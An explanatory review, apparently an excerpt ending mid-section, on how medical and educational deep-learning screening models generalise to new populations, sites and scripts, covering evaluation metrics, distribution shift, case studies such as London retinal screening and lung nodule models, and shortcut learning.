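# How Medical and Educational Deep-Learning Models Generalise Across Populations, Languages and Writing Systems

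## What does it mean for a screening model to generalise?

A screening model sorts many people into those who need a fuller assessment and those who do not. In medicine, a model may check retinal photographs or chest X-rays for signs of disease. In education, it may identify children with a reading disorder or students who are about to fail a course. A model learns to do this from examples, and it generalises to the extent that it also does it well for people who were not in those examples.

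How hard it is for a model to generalise to new people depends on who they are. Data are in-distribution when they come from the same population and process as the training data, and out-of-distribution when the population, site, language or process differs. A site is any hospital, clinic, school or screening programme that supplies data or uses a model. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use.

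### Training and testing a classifier

A deep-learning classifier is a mathematical function f with many adjustable weights. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of an X-ray, a sound recording or a student's record of past answers, and returns a number f(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the person has the condition being screened for. Musa, Prasad and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis* that older methods relied on people to choose the measurements, whereas deep networks build their own representation from raw pixels.

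Training needs pairs (x, y), in which the label y is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case, on the authority of a biopsy, say, or a psychologist's assessment. For each pair a program computes a penalty, usually the negative log-likelihood

−[y log f(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − f(x))],

and then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. A true case with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Since the average runs only over the training pairs, nothing in the procedure discourages shortcuts, features that predict the label in these data but not reliably elsewhere.

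*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually split their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on a training set, monitor progress on a validation set to keep the model from memorising its training examples, and score the finished model on a test set. In practice, they often reuse the same test set over many rounds of development, so information about it leaks into the model and the reported score is too high.

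### The measures

Turning a model's scores into decisions requires a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The test included 894 women, 434 with a malignant tumour and 460 with a benign one. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the women with malignant tumours (true positives, TP) and missed 20 (false negatives, FN). It also flagged 164 of the women with benign tumours (false positives, FP) and correctly left 296 unflagged (true negatives, TN).

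| Measure | Meaning | Formula | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of cases that the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% |
| Specificity | share of non-cases that it does not flag | TN / (TN + FP) | 64% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | share of flagged people who are cases | TP / (TP + FP) | 72% |
| Negative predictive value | share of unflagged people who are non-cases | TN / (TN + FN) | 94% |

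Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows when a patient is screened. A woman whom the model has flagged needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that she has the condition given that result.

Choosing a threshold requires a judgement about harms. Raising it spares more patients needless extensive surgery but misses more malignant tumours. Here, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each one that a malignant tumour justifies. Clinicians from different countries have suggested reasonable thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5% to 40%.

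The AUROC, which medical statisticians also call the c-statistic, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability P(f(x₁) > f(x₀)) that a random case x₁ scores higher than a random non-case x₀, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. Only the order of the scores affects the AUROC. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would have a stated risk above 1% and the model would flag nobody. This is one reason Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUROC, however high, is enough by itself to make a model useful.

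Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. A model is perfectly calibrated if P(y = 1 | f(x) = a) = a for every score a it gives. For example, 20% of the people with a predicted risk of 20% would have the condition. ADNEX did less well on calibration than on ranking. The women had 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of its predicted probabilities.

### Internal, external and local validation

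In medical statistics, "validation" means testing a finished model, which is not how machine-learning developers use a validation set. Internal validation tests the model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. External validation tests it on data from a source not used in training. The ADNEX figures come from external validation, because the model was developed on data from patients recruited between 1999 and 2012 and tested on data from women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Data from another hospital or country would also count as external. Local validation tests the model at the site that intends to use it, on the people it will serve there.

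A model can pass an external test and still perform worse afterwards. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis prediction model that Epic, which makes hospital record software, released as a single product for all its customers. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three healthcare systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64.

Youssef and colleagues conclude from such cases that external validation may not be necessary. They want models tested at every site before deployment, if need be in "silent mode", where the model runs on current patients without affecting their care, and retested for as long as they stay in use. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues also recommend local testing but ask for more external studies, because a series of them measures how much performance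 varies. One model that predicts death among hospital patients with COVID-19 had a pooled AUROC of 0.77 across 24 cohorts in 16 countries, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 in a new cohort.

The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. A local test matters more than one elsewhere if the model will be used only in its own hospital, as *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* also argues. When a screening model is offered to many sites, the spread of results across earlier sites is almost the only evidence a new site has before it collects its own data, and a single external result is weak evidence either way.

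### Three ways the data can change

Write P(x, y) for the joint distribution of inputs and labels at a site, that is, how often each combination occurs. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, regardless of their label. P(y) is the prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the condition. P(y | x) is the probability of the condition given the input, which the classifier estimates.

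In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) lists a different scanner and an older patient population among the causes. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026), which studies models that predict school admissions, gives an educational example that is only partly covariate shift. In 2022 more than half of the students fell into the top grade tier, and the models failed badly on that year's data for programmes that screen applicants by grade. Because places were limited, the value of a given grade depended on everyone else's grades, so the change in P(x) also changed P(y | x).

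Prevalence shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(y) while cases and non-cases each look the same as before. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, which Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from an online learning platform to test models that predict whether a student will get the next question right. The share of correct answers in those records fell from 72.8% in 2019–2020 to 66.0% in 2023–2024. The number of students also fell, from about 228,000 to 51,000, so the later students may well have differed in other ways too.

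Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), meaning that the same input now has a different probability of the label. It occurs when hospitals apply different diagnostic criteria or when different readers label the images. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays, they agreed unanimously on 52, and a model trained on one reader's labels would look worse when tested against another's. In education, if a university lowers its pass mark, a student with the same record becomes less likely to fail. Changes in teaching or in the design of a learning platform can have a similar effect. Lee and colleagues found that all five of their models lost AUROC as the gap between training and use grew to four years. The loss was about 0.03 for an older statistical model and 0.17 for a neural network with 12.4 million weights. They interpret this as concept shift, though their design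 does not rule out the effect of a changing student body.

Some changes fit none of the three neatly. Patients in poor regions often reach a doctor late, with advanced disease that looks different on an image, and this changes P(x | y). Real shifts are also often compound, as *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) stresses, so correcting one component may leave another uncorrected. A site also cannot always tell from the scores what has changed, because a rise in the average score may mean more disease or just a new scanner.

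### The same AUROC at a different prevalence

Consider a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and let it screen 1,000 people of whom 10% have the condition. It flags 90 of the 100 cases. It also flags 10% of the 900 non-cases, another 90 people, so half of those who get an alarm have the condition. At a site with a prevalence of 2% there are 20 cases, of whom the model flags 18, and 980 non-cases, of whom it flags 98. Now 18 alarms in 116 are correct, about 16%. With prevalence π the general formula is

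PPV = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

| Prevalence | Cases per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The model and its AUROC are the same in every row. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that a change in P(y) alone leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC unchanged. Sensitivity depends only on the scores of cases and specificity only on those of non-cases, so the ratio of cases to non-cases does not affect them.

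Net benefit, a measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend in their 2024 article, helps show whether screening is worth doing. It subtracts false alarms, weighted by their harm, from true ones. Suppose a programme would accept at most nine false alarms for each case found. At 10% prevalence, the model finds 90 cases and raises 90 false alarms per 1,000 people, so its net benefit is 90 − 90/9 = 80. At 2% prevalence, it is 18 − 98/9, or about 7. At 1%, it is 9 − 99/9 = −2, and the programme would do better not to use the model at that threshold. Overall accuracy, the share of people whom the model classifies correctly, would not show this decline because it stays at 90% throughout. At 2% prevalence, a model that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate, which is why *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* calls accuracy misleading for rare conditions.

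A model also loses its calibration when it is moved to a population with a different prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a person has the condition, given input x, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio P(x | y = 1) / P(x | y = 0). If a calibrated model gives someone a 50% risk where prevalence is 10%, the likelihood ratio is 9. With the same likelihood ratio and a prevalence of 2%, the odds are 9 × 2/98, a risk of about 16%, but the model will still report 50% until someone recalibrates it.

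EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is a real example of a model that ranked patients well but estimated their risk poorly. Van Calster and colleagues summarise its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, nearly three times the observed rate by the end. Patients' recorded characteristics implied a higher risk, but a smaller share of patients died, so P(x) and, this time, P(y | x) had probably both changed.

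### Case mix

A model can still score differently at two sites with the same prevalence if their case mix differs. Case mix is the make-up of a test population by severity, age, other illnesses and similar traits. It affects sensitivity because sensitivity is an average over kinds of case, weighted by how common each kind is at the site. If a model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, its sensitivity is 88% at a specialist clinic where 80% of cases are severe, and 67% in a school programme where 20% are severe.

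The AUROC also depends on case mix, because people who resemble one another are harder to rank. A study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease found a median AUROC of 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68. So about a third of the apparent decline arose because the validation patients were more alike, and the rest needs another explanation. Case mix can also raise a model's AUROC. In the ovarian tumour study, every model ranked patients better at oncology centres (AUROC 0.90 to 0.95) than elsewhere (0.85 to 0.93). Comparing the published AUROCs of two models is therefore risky unless both were tested on the same people.

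van Amsterdam proposes a rule for what to expect. In diagnosis the disease causes the signs, so a new case mix means a new P(y), and the AUROC should hold while calibration fails. In prognosis present traits cause a future outcome, so a new case mix means a new P(x). A perfectly calibrated model then stays calibrated, as long as the new inputs lie within the range of the training data, but its AUROC may move. An analysis of 1,170 external validations agrees in part: changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones. Only 16 of those validations concerned diagnostic models, however, and reviews of diagnostic tests do find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. The likely reason is that sites with more disease tend to see different disease. The constancy in the worked example is thus an idealisation, if a useful one.

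### Why a new language or script is a larger change

X-rays from a new hospital are the same kind of input as before, but input in a new language may be made up of different units. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) formally defines a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a distribution over it. Under this definition, going from hotel reviews to restaurant reviews changes the distribution, while going from English to Arabic changes the space.

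The effect is easy to count in text models, which first split text into tokens, pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) found that TinyLlama, a small language model, uses 1.34 tokens per word of Latin script and 22.60 per word of Kannada, a script of southern India. Its vocabulary contains only 2% of the Kannada characters, so most of the text is encoded as raw bytes. The multilingual model mBERT has no characters for Odia, a script of eastern India, and 87.9% of the tokens it produces from Odia text are an "unknown" marker that preserves nothing of the original words. Pramod measured tokens and not accuracy on any task, but *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (2025) links the two. It found that the disadvantage for unseen scripts closely tracks their share of unknown tokens, and that rewriting the text in familiar characters improves performance,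 even when the rewriting is an arbitrary cipher.

Handwriting and speech are less clear-cut. Photographs of Chinese and English pages are both grids of pixels, so the input space is formally the same. But a model trained only on English pages has seen no examples similar to the Chinese ones, and the result about stable calibration does not apply to inputs outside the range of the training data. Castro and colleagues note that there are no guarantees of performance for variation missing from the training set.

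## What happens when medical models are tested on new populations?

Some medical models keep their accuracy in published tests on new patients, while others fall almost to chance. Most of these tests change the patients, the scanners and the reasons for a scan all at once, so a low score alone does not show that the model works badly for a particular ethnic group or country.

### Early tests in radiology

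Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed studies that let them compare an algorithm's internal and external results. The studies covered too many diseases, body parts and measures for the reviewers to calculate an average loss. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, so any single loss or gain is uncertain. Yu and colleagues also urge caution about algorithms that score higher on external data than on internal data, because the external data may be unrepresentative or may have leaked into training.

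Allegretto, in *AI may not be generalizable to diverse mammography populations*, reports on a test by a team led by William Hsu at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The team ran an ensemble, a set of deep-learning models with combined outputs, from the DREAM Challenge mammography competition on 37,317 examinations of 26,817 women who had come for routine screening between 2010 and 2020. The ensemble did worse than it had in earlier, more homogeneous populations. Its sensitivity was 54% and its specificity 69%, against 82% and 93% for the radiologists who had originally read the images. Combining the ensemble with the radiologists' readings gave 81% and 92%, no better than the radiologists alone. The combination was less specific than the radiologists among Latina women, and both less sensitive and less specific among women who had already had breast cancer.

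The ensemble's AUROC of 0.85 fits poorly with its sensitivity of 54% and specificity of 69%. If 46% of cases score below the threshold and 31% of non-cases score above it, the model ranks at least 14% (0.46 × 0.31) of case and non-case pairs in the wrong order. Its AUROC could be 0.86 at most, and only if it ranked every other pair correctly. The team may have calculated the AUROC differently from the other two figures, and the ensemble may rank women better than its sensitivity suggests.

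### Eight retinal systems in one London programme

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can lead to blindness. England's National Health Service (NHS) regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and up to three trained graders examine each set of images. An automated system could screen the images first, set aside those without disease and leave the rest to the graders.

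*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial triage systems on all consecutive screening visits in North East London in 2021 and 2022. The data covered 202,886 visits by 126,365 people, with about 1.2 million images. Of the 201,438 visits with complete grades, 32% were by White patients, 17% by Black patients and 39% by South Asian patients. The area is among the most deprived in the country. The study treated the final human grade for the worse eye as the correct answer. No company had access to the human grades or had used this programme's images to develop its system.

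At 24,479 visits, the patient had referable disease, which the programme refers for specialist assessment. At about three quarters of these visits, the patient had mild retinopathy with damage at the macula, the centre of the retina. At only 1,978 did the patient have proliferative retinopathy, the most severe grade.

| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False positives, eyes without disease | Share of all visits flagged |
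|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight systems found nearly all of the severe disease. Their overall sensitivity varied mainly because of mild cases with macular damage, which human graders also find hard to agree on. False-positive rates varied much more, partly because the companies chose different thresholds. NEC's system, for example, missed very little because it flagged three visits in four. But thresholds cannot explain why EyeArt found more referable disease than Eyecheckup while flagging about half as many healthy patients. A person would look at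 every flagged set of images, so false alarms at this stage would take up graders' time but not send anyone to hospital. The researchers estimate that the systems would reduce the need for human grading by 26% to 77%.

For severe disease, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points across ethnic groups, sexes and levels of deprivation, and by up to seven points with age. False-positive rates varied more, differing between subgroups by 0.5 to 44 points within a single system. The appendix by Rudnicka and colleagues shows that the 44-point gap was between age groups, with DRISTi flagging 18.9% of disease-free patients aged 30 to 44 and 63.2% of those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils spoil many photographs of older eyes, and human graders also did worse on older patients' photographs.

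DRISTi also flagged 50.3% of White patients without disease, compared with 32.5% of South Asian patients. The White patients were older (64 on average, against 58), so age may explain part of this gap. The published tables break the results down by age and by ethnicity, but not by both. The direction of the errors also varied between systems. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt had a higher false-alarm rate for Black patients than for White patients (48.1% against 35.8%), while Retmarker had a higher rate for White patients than for South Asian patients (32.5% against 19.4%).

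Rudnicka and colleagues call the performance equitable, which is fair for severe disease, but the gaps are larger for referable disease as a whole. Retmarker detected 87.6% of referable cases in White patients and 80.3% in Black patients, and DRISTi detected 91.0% and 83.9%. The NHS requires its human graders to exceed 85%. DRISTi would meet that standard overall, at 87.2%, but not for Black patients.

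### Why the comparison needed 200,000 visits

A study can miss a failure in a small ethnic group because the group contains few cases. To guard against this, the London team wanted their estimates of sensitivity for proliferative disease to be about equally precise in the three main ethnic groups, as Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024) explain in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*.

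The precision of a sensitivity depends on the number of cases, n, and not on the number of people screened. If the observed sensitivity is p, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side, so halving its width takes four times as many cases. Fajtl and colleagues used an exact version of this calculation. For an observed sensitivity of 96% it gives these intervals:

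| Proliferative cases in the group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 600 | 94.1% to 97.4% |
| 300 | 93.1% to 97.9% |
| 100 | 90.0% to 98.9% |

The lower limit matters most for safety because it is the worst sensitivity still reasonably compatible with the data. The team decided in advance that the lower limits for the three groups should differ by no more than one percentage point. With 100,000 visits, they expected 200 to 300 proliferative cases in each of the White and South Asian groups but only 100 to 150 in the Black group, and the lower limits could have differed by as much as five points. With 200,000 visits, they expected about 600 cases in each of the White and South Asian groups and 300 in the Black group, which would reduce the difference to roughly one point. The actual counts were 677, 672 and 374, respectively.

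Proliferative disease was found at about 1% of visits, so the study had to be large. That size gave ample precision for more common grades of disease in every group. Equal precision across groups means the study would have had a similar chance of detecting a failure in any of them, although a system could still perform better in some groups than in others.

### Differences between sites and clinical settings

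The London images all came from a single programme. In SCARLET-1, a prostate study that Yesil (2026) summarises in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, researchers trained and internally tested a model on 20,471 MRI examinations from 14 countries, then tested it on 1,974 other patients in 12 countries. The AUROC was 0.86 in a diagnostic dataset and 0.89 and 0.84 in two screening datasets. The model met the study's preset criterion for being interchangeable with an average radiologist. Age, ethnicity, the location of the cancer and baseline risk shifted the mean AUROC by only 0.02.

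The AUROC varied far more between sites. It was below 0.80 at 7 of the 25 sites and 0.90 or above at 8. It also varied with scan quality, from 0.88 on the best scans to 0.78 on poor ones. Chance must account for some of the spread between sites. If these sites supplied the 1,974 external patients, they average 79 patients each. At a site with 25 cancers among 79 patients and a true AUROC of 0.87, the measured value would usually fall between 0.77 and 0.97. But fewer than one in ten such sites would have a measured AUROC below 0.80, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the spread.

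Even when scanners are similar, the patients in a test differ depending on why they were scanned. Lung nodules are small spots that may or may not be cancer. Some are found when smokers are screened and others by chance in scans done for another purpose, and doctors biopsy the most suspicious ones. *No winners* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested eight cancer prediction models on nine cohorts that covered all three settings. Each model had already reached an AUROC above 0.75 on a separate group of patients. Two were regression formulas based on clinical data and a radiologist's description of the nodule. Of the six deep-learning models, two used a single CT scan, two compared successive scans, and two combined a scan with clinical data. In the published version, *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models* (2025), the share of patients with cancer ranges from 3% to 65% across the cohorts.

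No model performed best everywhere. Sybil, which reads a single scan, had an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out patients from the US screening trial that supplied its training data, and 0.779 in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's screening programme. Only 24 of the 882 Vanderbilt patients had cancer, so the usual formula for sampling error gives a margin of about 0.1 on either side. That is far wider than the preprint's interval (0.768 to 0.789), and it means Sybil's true drop could be negligible or twice as large as measured. Among Pittsburgh patients with nodules found by chance, Sybil reached 0.889, slightly above its score in the US trial.

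The Brock model, one of the regression formulas, shows how far a single model's results can range:

- A version of it scored above 0.90 in a trial in British Columbia, according to *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025).
- González Maldonado, Delorme and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Prediction Models for Identifying Malignancy in Pulmonary Nodules*, found excellent ranking and calibration for models from the same Canadian study when they applied them to 1,159 participants in a German screening trial.
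- Li and colleagues measured 0.873 in Pittsburgh, 0.789 in the US screening trial and 0.624 in a cohort from 12 US centres called DECAMP.

The DECAMP result is partly due to the cohort's design. Its investigators matched patients with and without cancer by nodule size, which is one of the inputs to the Brock formula, so the matching removed much of the information the formula relies on. The models did badly on biopsied nodules, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.62, because of a similar selection. Doctors had already dealt with the easy cases, and the remaining patients were hard to tell apart.

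Models that used more information performed better on new populations. DeepLungIPN, which combines a scan with clinical data and a blood test, reached 0.943 in Pittsburgh, a site outside its training data. The models that compare successive scans or add clinical data never fell below 0.727. However, Li and colleagues could not test these models on the biopsied nodules, which were the hardest test, because data were missing.

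Deep-learning models for lung nodules also performed differently depending on how the nodules were found. *Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled specificity of 0.84 for nodules found in screening and 0.70 for those found by accident. Sensitivity was 0.84 in the screening group and 0.90 in the other. The confidence intervals overlap, but a clinic moving a model between these settings should expect a different balance of false positives and missed cancers.

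### When the estimated risk is wrong

Some models are used to decide whom to invite for a scan. Their calibration matters as much as their ranking, because a programme invites everyone whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations* (Wong, 2026) summarises a cohort study of 16 models that predict lung cancer. All 16 underestimated the risk for non-Hispanic Black participants, and most also did so for non-Hispanic White participants. For example, if a programme invited people with an estimated risk above 1.5%, and its model estimated only two thirds of the true risk in one group, someone in that group with a true risk of 2% would have an estimated risk of about 1.3% and would not be invited.

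A model that is miscalibrated for a group, such as Black patients, can still serve that group better than the rule it replaces. The 16 models generally selected more people for screening than the current criteria do. *Risk Model–Based Lung Cancer Screening and Racial and Ethnic Disparities* compares selection by estimated risk with the 2021 national guidelines, which rely on age and the amount smoked, among 105,261 US adults with a history of smoking. Under the guidelines, the ratio of people eligible for screening to people who developed lung cancer was 53% lower for African American people than for White people. Selection by estimated risk narrowed this gap.

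Calibration also worsened in a test that Yesil (2026) describes in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*. The researchers trained a model on Asian benchmark data to sort pregnant women by health risk from measurements such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose, then tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model is an ensemble of conventional methods (random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines), not a deep network.

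| Measure | Internal validation | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.964 | 0.865 |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of people with similar predictions. A rise from under 5 percentage points to 23 makes the predicted risks close to useless, although the model still ranks women by risk fairly well.

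In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. That group contains only about 127 women, and the confidence interval (0.430 to 0.732) is so wide that the model could be anything from useless to moderately good for them. Glucose is also one of the model's inputs, so some of this fall comes from case mix and would appear in Asia too.

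The internal score may also overstate how well the model performed on its original population. The researchers removed 1,987 duplicate records and were left with 1,524 external ones. A model can score well by memorising records that appear in both the training and the test data, so anyone who used these public datasets without cleaning them would have reported too high a figure. The choice of training dataset also mattered. On the Nigerian records, models trained on data from the Kaggle and UCI repositories reached 0.920, while those trained on data from the Mendeley repository reached 0.816. Part of the apparent difference between Asia and Africa may therefore come from the datasets.

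### Which systems get tested, and where

Rudnicka and colleagues invited 25 companies to the London comparison, and 17 did not take part. Eighteen companies expressed interest at first, but only nine were still willing once they had the details. Four of these withdrew, and three newcomers brought the total to eight. The reasons for withdrawing included that companies could not deliver the software in time, that its outputs were not specific to diabetic retinopathy, and that companies were not confident it would do well on London's images. One company could not run its software offline, which the data-protection rules required. Google Health and Digital Diagnostics, the maker of a system called IDx-DR, were among the companies that did not take part.

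The figures for the eight systems therefore cover only companies that agreed to have their results published under their own names. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have developed their systems on similar populations and that other companies may have feared poor results. If so, the range of 83.7% to 98.7% is better than the range for the whole market. The difference cannot be calculated, because a refusal for technical reasons is not evidence of a system's accuracy. A health service cannot rely on the London results when buying a product that was not tested there.

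An earlier comparison in the United States had worse results. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that, in a test on images from 23,724 veterans at two centres, sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and one system detected only 74% of proliferative disease. The difference from London could be due to newer software, different photographs or different participants.

Published results can also make models look better than they are. Fajtl and colleagues note that studies run by vendors typically give more optimistic results than independent tests of the same systems, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limit of their review. Even without biased reporting, models chosen for high scores tend to do worse on a second test, because some of those scores were partly due to luck. Li and colleagues chose models that had already scored well on separate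 patients, so the models' average score would fall at the next site even if the population were the same.

Small or artificial test sets also make results less reliable. *Vision-Language Model-Based Semantic-Guided Imaging Biomarker for Lung Nodule Malignancy Prediction* (2025) reports a fall in AUROC from 0.895 on internal data to 0.763 and 0.768 on two external sets. Those sets contained only 70 and 51 cases, about half of them cancers, and one consisted entirely of people who had never smoked. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) reports a much higher external AUROC, 0.945, for another lung model, with little variation by scanner, age or sex. Its independent cohort had 91 patients with cancer and 182 without, so a third had the disease, compared with 3% in Vanderbilt's screening programme. Prevalence alone would not change the AUROC, but researchers who assemble a cohort this way may also leave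 out the ambiguous patients found in a real programme.

The London study avoided these problems by including every consecutive visit in a deprived and ethnically mixed area. But conditions there favoured the systems, because staff follow a national protocol with approved cameras, dilated pupils and two standard views of each eye. Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the better systems can safely be used in screening programmes around the world, and their evidence supports this for programmes that take photographs to a similar standard. A clinic that used cheaper cameras or did not dilate pupils would differ from the London sites in the way that mattered most in the prostate study.

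## Why do models fail on people unlike those they learned from?

Models fail on new populations for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the cause. A model may have learned a shortcut, the new site may use different equipment, the labels may reflect how one hospital works, or the training data may include too few people from some group. The most informative studies separate these causes by changing one factor and keeping the others constant.

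### Shortcuts

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of shortcuts. Some shortcuts come from correlations that exist in the world. For example, waterbirds usually appear against water, so a model learning to tell them from landbirds can rely on the background. Other shortcuts come from the way people collect data, for example if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

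The best-known medical case comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on chest X-rays from two sites, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia prevalence was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A second network, trained to recognise the hospital, identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped the network identify the hospital, but so did most other parts of the image.

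The pneumonia model had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from its two training hospitals combined, and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Most of this drop arose because recognising a patient's hospital had inflated the model's combined score. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. The model's AUROC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so it did no worse in Indiana than within either training hospital.

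To isolate the shortcut, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only the share of cases from each hospital varied.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at the NIH | AUROC, training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
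| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data, the better the model did on patients from the training hospitals and the worse it did on patients from Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.09. But all five models were tested on the same Indiana patients, and their scores fall in exactly the order we would expect if the models used the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Merging two datasets can create such a shortcut even if neither contains one by itself.

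### A worked example

Suppose a true sign of disease gives the right answer for 80% of patients everywhere. A hospital marker, such as a token in the corner of the image, gives the right answer for 95% of patients at the hospital where the model was trained and 50% elsewhere. Cases and non-cases are equally common, and errors from the sign and the marker are independent.

| | Share of patients at home | Share elsewhere |
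|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76% | 40% |
| Only the marker right | 19% | 10% |
| Only the sign right | 4% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 10% |

At home, the sign and the marker disagree for 23 of every 100 patients, and the marker is right for 19 of those 23. The most accurate rule there therefore always follows the marker. It is right 95% of the time at home but only 50% of the time elsewhere, no better than chance. A rule that followed the sign would be right 80% of the time in both places, but a developer who compared the two rules by internal validation would reject it.

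A network that minimises the usual penalty still uses the sign, adding its evidence to the marker's. The marker gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 and the sign a weight of ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.4. If both point to disease, the predicted risk is 99%, and if only the marker does, it is 83%. At a threshold of 50%, the network's decisions therefore depend only on the marker. The sign still affects the order of the scores, so the AUROC falls from 0.98 where the network was trained to 0.65 elsewhere, rather than to 0.5. The sign alone would have an AUROC of 0.80 in both places.

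### Shortcuts that a model does not need

In this example the marker adds information that the sign lacks. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found two mechanisms that lead models to rely on shortcuts even when the true sign is always right. They call these geometric and statistical skews.

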